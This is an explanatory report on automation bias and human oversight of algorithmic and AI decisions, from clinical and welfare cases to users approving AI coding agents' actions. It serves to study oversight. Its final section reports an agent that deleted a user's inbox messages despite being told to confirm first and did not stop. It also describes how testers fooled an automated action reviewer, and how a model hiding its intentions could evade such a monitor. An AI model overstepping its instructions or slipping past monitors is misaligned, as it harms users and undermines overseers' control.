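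Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that noticing the bias wouldn't have been enough. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also said that they rarely learned how their decisions turned out and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Incentives are a plausible cause of this behaviour, but we can't tell how much they contributed, because the interview sample was small and made up of volunteers, and the experiment never varied the pay scheme. The benefits office would have a similar problem if it judged caseworkers on how much money they saved.

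### Overriding a better model

The strongest evidence that experts under-use AI comes from radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient that the AI didn't have did improve it.

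Alex Moehring said in an interview (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*) that the AI alone did better than about three-quarters of the more than 225 radiologists. The radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's predictions. This made them more accurate when the predictions were confident, especially when the AI predicted with confidence that nothing was wrong. When the predictions were uncertain, the radiologists did worse than with no prediction, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

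Agarwal and colleagues explain their results by two departures from Bayesian updating, the rule for combining evidence. If the starting chances are even and the sources are independent, the rule is to convert each source's probability into odds and multiply the odds. Suppose a caseworker's own enquiries put a claimant's chance of being eligible at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the model, using other evidence, puts it at 95% (19 to 1). The product is 19 to 4, or 83%, so the caseworker should grant the claim. One departure was that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. A caseworker who gave the model half its proper weight, by taking the square root of its odds, would arrive at 52%, barely better than even.

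The second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it came from the same X-ray. If a caseworker and a model both arrive at 70% from the same payslips, the right answer is still 70%. Multiplying the odds as if they had separate evidence gives 84%. The first mistake leads people to override good suggestions, and the second makes them too sure when the suggestion agrees with them. Telling reviewers to trust the AI more, or less, would not correct both. An earlier 2023 version of the paper concluded that it is rarely best for a person and an AI to handle a case together unless these mistakes can be corrected.

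Reviewers' professional habits may determine which mistake they mainly make. Moehring described a second experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that was 95% sure a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. Their main problem was overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists judged their own information about right but neglected the AI's.

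A similar failure occurs with language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* (2026) reports a study in which medical teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they test. When the teachers disagreed with the AI, they were right only 29.4% of the time. That is close to the 31% for the hypothetical caseworker, who is right on 80% of claims, when disagreeing with a model that is right on 90%.

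These results fit the 2024 review by Vaccaro and co-authors, and so does the heart-sound experiment. Listeners who had the AI's help never matched the better of the AI alone and the unaided listeners. They did worse than the AI in the first block, when the AI was good, and worse than the unaided listeners in the other three. According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal JAMA warns that doctors who oversee AI might make patients' care worse.

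Averages like these compare a person and a system working together with whichever of them does better alone, which is a demanding standard for a safety measure. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still prevent a few disastrous errors. But the reviewer has to be good at catching those errors, and the experiments on wrong suggestions give little reason to assume that reviewers are.

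### Time, fatigue and rare errors

Time pressure can't fully explain why reviewers accept wrong suggestions. Physicians in the ChatGPT trial had over 12 minutes per case, and the heart-sound listeners could replay each recording as often as they liked, yet both groups accepted wrong suggestions. None of these experiments compared short deadlines with long ones, so they provide little evidence of how much deadlines worsen the problem. In *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025), a survey and interview study, some physicians feared that pressure for productivity would lead to blind trust, and one predicted, "I simply wouldn't check it anymore".

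The trials also provide little evidence about how well people catch rare errors. Suggestions were wrong in half of the cases for one group in the ChatGPT trial and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. The benefits office's model is wrong on 10% of claims, and a good medical system might be wrong far less often. If Wolfe's result on visual search applies to reviewing suggestions, people would miss a larger share of errors in practice than in these trials. Fatigue would also increase that share, since a working week is much longer than a laboratory session with 40 heart sounds.

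Some differences could work in the other direction. A doctor with a real patient may take more care than a volunteer with a written case, and can ask the patient another question. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial in ordinary clinical care, researchers checked whether doctors had copied from a chatbot's assessments by trying to tell from the doctors' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot. They did little better than chance. That is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught, because nobody had planted any.

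Lack of independent information seems to matter a good deal, judging by the gap between inexperienced and very experienced mammogram readers. The earlier study of company emissions figures supports this, since people missed far more errors when spotting them required knowledge of the counting rules. But an experiment with Greek teachers shows that people can let an error stand even when they have all the information they need.

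### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute Qazi and colleagues' interpretation of their own trial, arguing that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also mislead a doctor, and nobody would call that automation bias.

The trial can't answer this, because everyone in it received advice from ChatGPT. To separate the two accounts, an experiment needs a group that gets the same wrong suggestion with a human's name on it. Ideally it also has a group with no suggestion. If A₀ is accuracy without a suggestion, and A(human) and A(AI) are accuracy with the same wrong suggestion under each label, then

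A₀ − A(AI) = [A₀ − A(human)] + [A(human) − A(AI)].

The left side is the total harm from a wrong AI suggestion. The first bracket is the harm a wrong suggestion does from any source, and the second is the additional harm when it comes from an AI. For example, if caseworkers are right on 80% of claims alone, 60% with a colleague's wrong suggestion and 55% with the model's, then 20 of the 25 percentage points lost are due to receiving a wrong suggestion from any source, and the other 5 are due to its coming from the model.

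In two large experiments, some participants were told that the advice they saw came from a human. The first, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each person got accurate advice on six X-rays and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

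Wrong advice made diagnoses much worse under either label. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice. The label made no statistically significant difference to the diagnoses. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although a small effect of the label could have gone undetected because each person received only two wrong suggestions.

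The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed an AI had produced it, but they followed it just the same. Asking reviewers whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether they rely on it. The ratings also vary between studies. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), where all the advice was correct, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice.

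The second experiment did find an effect of the label, but only in one direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. The label attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made the 5 too lenient.

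When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. The paper's headline figure, a gap 22% larger with the AI label, comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics and for differences between subjects and counties. The raw averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

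So the teachers deferred to a harsh AI a little more than to a harsh colleague. If caseworkers behaved the same way, wrongful refusals would be the errors they were most likely to accept because a machine had made them. But the original mark was three points off, and the teachers left roughly half of that error uncorrected whether the mark was attributed to an AI or a colleague. The AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. No group marked the exercise without seeing a 5, so some of the rest may reflect the teachers' own grading habits, such as a reluctance to give anyone 2 out of 10.

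Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. This explanation is less convincing, because they asked about competence after the teachers had marked the work, and teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient versions. The effect seemed strongest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, but the estimates for some of these groups overlap.

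No experiment here has both of the groups that the equation needs:

| Experiment | Measured answers without a suggestion | Gave the same wrong suggestion a human label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qazi and colleagues, ChatGPT diagnoses | No | No |
| Schlicker and colleagues, heart sounds | Yes, in one group | No |
| Gaudeul and colleagues, hiring and lending | Yes | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues, chest X-rays | Yes | No |
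| Gaube and colleagues, chest X-rays | No | Yes |
| Goulas and colleagues, school marks | No | Yes |

On this evidence, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are mostly right. Much of the harm from a wrong suggestion occurs whether a person or a machine makes it, though the machine's authority sometimes adds a little more. The same objection applies to claims of algorithm aversion. The recruiters who ignored the Joint Research Centre's AI might also have ignored a human adviser, because people often discount advice from others. That experiment had no human adviser for comparison.

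The dispute is partly about definitions. If automation bias means relying too heavily on an automated output, the physicians in the ChatGPT trial showed it, whether or not they would also have believed a colleague. Someone wrongly refused a benefit suffers the same harm whether the wrong suggestion came from a machine or a person. The source matters more when an organisation decides what to change. If any suggestion can sway caseworkers, warning them about machines would do little, and replacing the model with a junior colleague's draft decisions might not remove the effect either. A second reviewer who can see the first one's answer is also receiving a suggestion, which could weaken the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification.

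## Rubber-stamping in public agencies and companies

Outside experiments, researchers rarely know which suggestions were wrong. They may know how often staff overrode a system, and sometimes how long each review took. A low override rate could mean that reviewers weren't checking the suggestions, or that the system was rarely wrong. To show rubber-stamping, a critic needs other evidence that reviewers did no checks that could have caught errors.

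### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

In 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles". The first was for people who seemed likely to find work without much support. The second gave access to the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs. About a third of the unemployed were put in the third profile, which shut them out of nearly all the regular programmes, and they had no way to appeal.

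The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. It took eight answers, such as age and education, from existing records, and a job counsellor filled in another 16 during an interview. Each answer was worth a set number of points, and the totals determined the profile. The counsellor could then accept or change the profile.

Counsellors changed the system's result in 0.58% of cases, according to a ministry figure that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once, so many of them knew it existed. Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital-rights group, was the first outside organisation to investigate the system. Its October 2015 report drew on statistics from 100 labour offices and on interviews with officials and unemployed people. The group criticised the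 system as opaque and discriminatory, and called for a right of appeal.

Changing a profile took more effort than accepting it. The counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and a message warned that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the system's abolition, adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, but that lack of time was the main obstacle. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each answer the counsellor had to enter. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

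The ministry's own changes make it hard to believe that the correction rate was low because the profiles were nearly always right. The ministry had set the cut-off scores so that 60% of people would fall into the second profile and 20% into each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed. If each person had one right profile, at least one version must have been wrong about more than 5% of people, because the two versions disagreed about more than 10%. A later count put counsellors' corrections at below 4%, so some errors must have got through even if every correction was justified.

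The counsellors' bosses were also critical of the system. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. Staff who accept the output of a system they consider useless are not showing automation bias in the usual sense. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found that staff criticised the system but were reluctant to override it, and attributed this to policy and organisation. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) also lists professionalism and the technology itself as causes.

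Some counsellors had a reason to leave a bad result unchanged. One called it "a big plus" that people in the third profile needed little of her attention, which left her more time for those she could help.

But the 0.58% understates how much the counsellors influenced the outcome. They decided how to phrase the questions and which of the listed answers to tick, and the unemployed person could not see the list or what was ticked. For example, homelessness was not among the 22 listed obstacles to finding work, so counsellors ticked something close, such as "too much competition", or asked whether the person also had one of the listed problems. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. A counsellor who steers the answers does not need to override the result and so leaves no justification for anyone to inspect, which makes this influence a weak safeguard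 for the unemployed person.

Practice also varied between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer's result settled the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. A national override rate averages across offices, so it doesn't show this variation.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on narrower grounds, because the government rather than parliament had decided which personal data the system would use. The government abolished profiling in 2019. Neither the ruling nor the abolition settled how much checking a counsellor should have done.

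### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme has no comparable override rate because the welfare department had largely removed the reviewer. Between 2015 and 2019, the department compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person supplied no proof of actual pay, the software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

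This was a fixed rule, and it failed when someone's income changed during the year. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The annual income is A$26,000, so the software assumes A$1,000 a fortnight throughout and calculates a debt for the months on benefits. Compliance officers used to investigate such mismatches before the department claimed any money. Under Robodebt, the person who received the letter had to investigate, sometimes by finding payslips that were several years old.

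Officials also had a financial reason not to look too closely at whether the debts were real, because the scheme had entered the federal budget as a measure that would save more than A$1 billion. In July 2023, the royal commission's report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". By then, the government had conceded in court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. It had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

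Most of these cases were not strictly rubber-stamping, because there was often nobody to approve the decisions. The UK exams regulator, Ofqual, came closer to having overseers in 2020, when an algorithm adjusted students' grades and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

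### Bulk denials by US health insurers

Doctors at the insurer Cigna did have the power to overrule its software. The system, called PxDx, also followed a fixed rule. It compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna would pay for with that diagnosis. Cigna paid matching claims automatically and sent the rest to its doctors, who could approve payment or sign a denial.

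In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting a batch of 50 denials took about ten seconds. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment.

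Review times are better evidence here than an override rate would be. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim could include a few careful reviews, but not many. If the doctors had spent two minutes on one claim in a hundred, they would have had no recorded time left for the other 99. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, however good the list was. Denying claims that quickly is rubber-stamping by the definition used here, even if every denial was correct. The review times don't show how many denials were wrong.

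The case against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns a tool that did learn from data. The tool, nH Predict, used past patients' records to predict how long someone would need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. The company says the tool does not make coverage decisions. But in 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. On a 20-day prediction, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is under five hours. If managers applied the target to individual patients, an employee couldn't have extended such a stay by a day without missing the target.

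The patients suing UnitedHealth say that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. By their own account, though, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those patients probably have the best cases. The reversals would then show that about two in every 1,000 denials were wrong, and would be very weak evidence about the other 998. The staff targets are stronger evidence, because they explain why a reviewer who disagreed with a prediction might have followed it anyway.

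In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The next month, a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to proceed. These rulings let the patients argue their cases but did not decide whether the insurers' reviews were adequate.

### Risk scores in Durham

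Some accusations of rubber-stamping rest on weaker evidence. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), a model trained on past custody records. It rated a suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, and officers decided whether to charge the suspect or offer a place on a rehabilitation programme. In September 2025 the EDPS presented HART as a classic case of automation bias, because officers frequently followed its ratings.

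But the EDPS gives no figure for how often officers followed the ratings or how often the ratings were wrong. Officers would also have followed good ratings. A few lines later, the EDPS is more careful and mentions only concerns that officers "might rely excessively" on the tool.

The advice it draws from such cases applies even if the accusation is not proved. If reviewers lean heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and design its oversight to match. One researcher calls this arrangement "quasi-automation".

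### A hotline where workers overrode the wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers in real use can catch a system's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at its child-welfare hotline take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to "screen in", or send for investigation. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which was trained on the county's referrals from 2010 to 2014. The tool uses administrative records, such as past welfare contacts and criminal history, to estimate the chance that the authorities will place each child outside the home and the chance that someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the case, on a scale from 1 to 20.

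The tool labelled a call a "mandatory screen-in" if a child's placement score was 18 or more, but a worker could still screen the call out with a supervisor's approval.

After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been feeding the tool wrong inputs, often zeros where the records held something else. Many scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. This created something close to an experiment with planted errors, though it was unplanned and involved real children. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores shown on screen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

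| Calls | Share that workers screened in |
| --- | --- |
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 on screen, recalculated score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 on screen, all other calls | around 30% |

Workers overrode 34% of the mandatory labels overall and 43% of the mistaken ones. The overall figure includes the mistaken labels, so workers overrode correct labels somewhat less often than 34%, and the real gap was a little wider than nine points. Workers did much better with scores that were too low. They screened in calls that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the fault had lowered the placement score by more than 12 points.

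The workers did pay attention to the tool. Before the tool was introduced, they screened in 58% of the calls that would have deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. Later events also suggest that they chose well which scores to override. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

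These results are good but not spectacular. Workers still accepted 57% of the mistaken labels, and outside the highest band they showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high. "Mistaken" here means only that the score differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. The model could be wrong about a child even then, so a worker might have had a good reason to investigate a call whose label was mistaken. Some scores also changed on recalculation because information about the adults in a case had changed since the call, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the fault.

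The county's own figures also show many overrides. *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) reports that staff agreed with 61% of the mandatory labels between December 2016 and November 2018. The tool later gained a "low-risk protocol", which sets the default to no investigation if the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven. The department reports in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that supervisors regularly override both this default and the mandatory label.

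Neither an override rate of 39% nor one of 0.58% is enough to show whether oversight is good or bad. The county can investigate only a limited number of calls, and it screened in around 45% of them both before and after the tool arrived. Workers therefore had a reason to override some mandatory labels even when the scores were right. The evidence that they were checking the scores is that they treated right and wrong ones differently, which a shortage of investigators can't easily explain.

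Allegheny's workers may have done better than the Polish counsellors because they had information that the tool lacked. They had heard the call, which was not among the tool's inputs, and they could open the county's records and find the correct entry where the tool had received a zero. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, they also had time to look. A barrier to overriding can't fully explain the difference, since Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval and the Polish counsellors needed a written justification.

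Meeting the unemployed person face to face should have helped the Polish counsellors, but they usually had only a few minutes. The ministry also kept the scoring formula secret until a court intervened, so wrong scores were hard to spot. Cigna's doctors were allowed to examine patients' records, but 1.2 seconds per claim was too little time to do so.

The Allegheny screen showed a score without explanation, and De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether this helped. If workers had seen the inputs, they might have noticed the zeros and reported the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

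It is less clear whether the overrides made the system fairer. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change the gap between Black and white children. A later study, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them.

All of these workers had learned to screen calls without a score, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether people hired after the tool arrived would be as good at noticing its errors.

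## Approving the actions of AI agents

The reviewers described so far judged one suggestion per case. Someone working with an AI agent may have to approve or reject dozens of proposed actions in an afternoon, such as running a command, deleting a file or sending an email. Some of these actions can't be undone.

### What a permission request contains

Suppose an analyst at the benefits office asks a coding agent to repair the script that exports caseworkers' decisions for retraining. The agent is a language model connected to tools. At each step the model writes an action, often a computer command, and the surrounding program either runs it or requests the analyst's approval first.

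In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a request for approval might show the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and the question "Do you want to proceed?" According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can answer "yes", "yes, and don't ask again" or "no". Some requests also let the user switch to automated review. A user who refuses can add a comment explaining why, which the agent takes into account as it continues.

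Choosing "Don't ask again" turns one answer into a rule. Here the program would save the pattern `npm test *` and then run matching commands without requesting approval, including in later sessions on the same project. Permission to edit files, by contrast, lasts only until the session ends. The saved rule matches only a command's text, not its effect. `npm test` runs whatever the project's test script contains, so if the agent later changes the script, the old approval covers the new contents too.

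*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, argues that "always allow" options silently widen what the user trusts. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues advise developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve actions because they are tired or short of time.

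The surrounding program should enforce the rules, because an instruction in the conversation influences what the model proposes but doesn't block any action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

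Approval requests often give people too little information to judge an action. Most products display a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the crucial information sometimes lies outside the action itself. An analyst might let the agent read claimants' records and later let it upload a report, without realising that the report contains the records. Checking the finished script wouldn't reveal this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that an action's effects may never appear in the code.

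A request for clarification requires more from the analyst than a request for permission. If the agent asks whether the export should include withdrawn claims, it hasn't yet chosen, and the analyst has to supply a fact or a preference. A permission request needs only consent, which the analyst can give by clicking without reading the request.

### What the usage data record

Most of the public figures are Anthropic's own, published in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it.

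| Measure in Claude Code | Result | Published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission requests that users approved | 97% | August |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% | August |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | February |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced users | February |

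The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic gives no sample or period for the 97% approval rate. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a rate of 93%, also without a sample, so it's unclear whether approval became more common.

Users seem to examine plans more closely than single commands, but they may also have more to disagree with in a plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It used a model to classify decisions and found that people made about 70% of those on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average. Approval rates for plans also vary between tools. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a system called HULA, whose users approved 82% of plans.

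Many users turn off some or all permission requests. As of June 2026, 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often, and they also interrupt more. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That's plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a harmful action. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories don't distinguish these from the rest. People who keep using the tool for 750 sessions may also have differed from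 other users at the start.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to request approval. Anthropic cautions that these may not be the right moments to ask. Tests by Trinh and colleagues also suggest this, since agents did not ask about many of the gaps in their instructions. The agent may ask less often now, because the automated mode that became the default in August also nudges it to continue without clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation.

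### How many harmful actions get through

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, while accepting that most requests are probably safe. As with the caseworkers' acceptance rate, we can't infer reflexive clicking from the approval rate without knowing how many requests were harmful, and Anthropic doesn't give that figure. If 3% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. If one in 1,000 were harmful, the 3% of requests that users refused could include all of the harmful ones or none.

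To measure the miss rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, a miss rate of 86.4%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

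The automated reviewer caught 800 commands that testers approved, and testers caught six that it allowed. It follows that both caught 137 and both missed 110. Using them together would therefore have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated reviewer alone.

This is a poor result for human approval, even allowing for the setting. The testers had no project of their own at risk, so a developer working on a live database might be more careful. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. That looks like declining attention, although testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused.

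People did better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, involving email and purchases among other things. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request. Judging by Yan's figures, people who decided whether to approve each action individually let through about 40% of these. But going beyond a request isn't always harmful, and such actions were much more common in the experiment than dangerous ones are likely to be in practice.

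Data from real use are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But a model graded the harm, and users had mostly chosen their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the system flagged, so they don't measure the risk of harm in an ordinary session.

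*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative requests, with some involving both. Such reports leave out the harmful actions that users refused, so they can't be used to calculate how often users miss harmful actions.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

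Mitchell and colleagues blame the design of agents more than their users. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by damaging both attention and skill.

Users judge an agent's work while trying to do their own. The agent's reasoning, tool choices and intermediate results arrive faster than anyone can read them, and judging one request may require remembering several earlier steps. After many approvals, people stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

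Skill would decline more slowly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, leaving them less prepared for the rare failure. As evidence that AI has this effect, the paper cites an observational study of skill loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

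The claim about attention is fairly well supported. Anthropic's trial is also consistent with it, although the company draws very different conclusions. The claim about skill is mostly an inference from other work. We can't infer from brain connectivity during essay writing whether someone can spot a dangerous command, and none of the cited studies shows agent users getting worse at this over months of use. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call for research on the effect in different settings.

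They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan in progress. This difference is real, but it only shows that adapting to agents is harder, and people may still manage it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that these help but also need a reader's attention, and that a wrong explanation can mislead. They reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, because it relies on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

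### The case for asking less often

If people stop reading approval requests after the fiftieth, one remedy is to send fewer. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. Their proposals include limits on what an agent may do without approval and automated checks of anything that doesn't need human judgment. They disagree more with the developers about how much a person can still do after handing over the routine steps.

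An organisation can start by limiting what the agent can reach. If the analyst's agent can't reach the claimants' database, reviewers don't have to catch a request to delete it. OpenAI runs its coding agent, Codex, in a sandbox, a restricted environment that controls which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. Ordinary actions inside the sandbox don't need approval.

Software can then screen the actions that cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. A separate model approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, so a person was asked about only three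 actions.

The screening model makes mistakes too. Anthropic's version receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't persuade it to approve an action. In an early test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history.

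Trębacz and colleagues add that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that the reviewer isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check.

That leaves people to approve the high-stakes actions. In Anthropic's February sample of nearly a million tool uses by agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible, so asking for approval of those alone would mean about eight requests per 1,000 actions. But reversibility is too narrow a test, because an agent can read a confidential file without changing anything. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners also set firm limits around sensitive data and privileged access.

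When Anthropic introduced automated review, it said the change was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully. It made this mode the default in August because its tests suggested that typical users don't check that carefully, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also argues that laws should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, and shouldn't require approval of every action. The trial supports the case against requiring approval of every action. The proposed focus on monitoring and intervention needs its own evidence, because being able to stop an agent doesn't help if nobody notices when to do it. A later section covers how to test monitoring and intervention.

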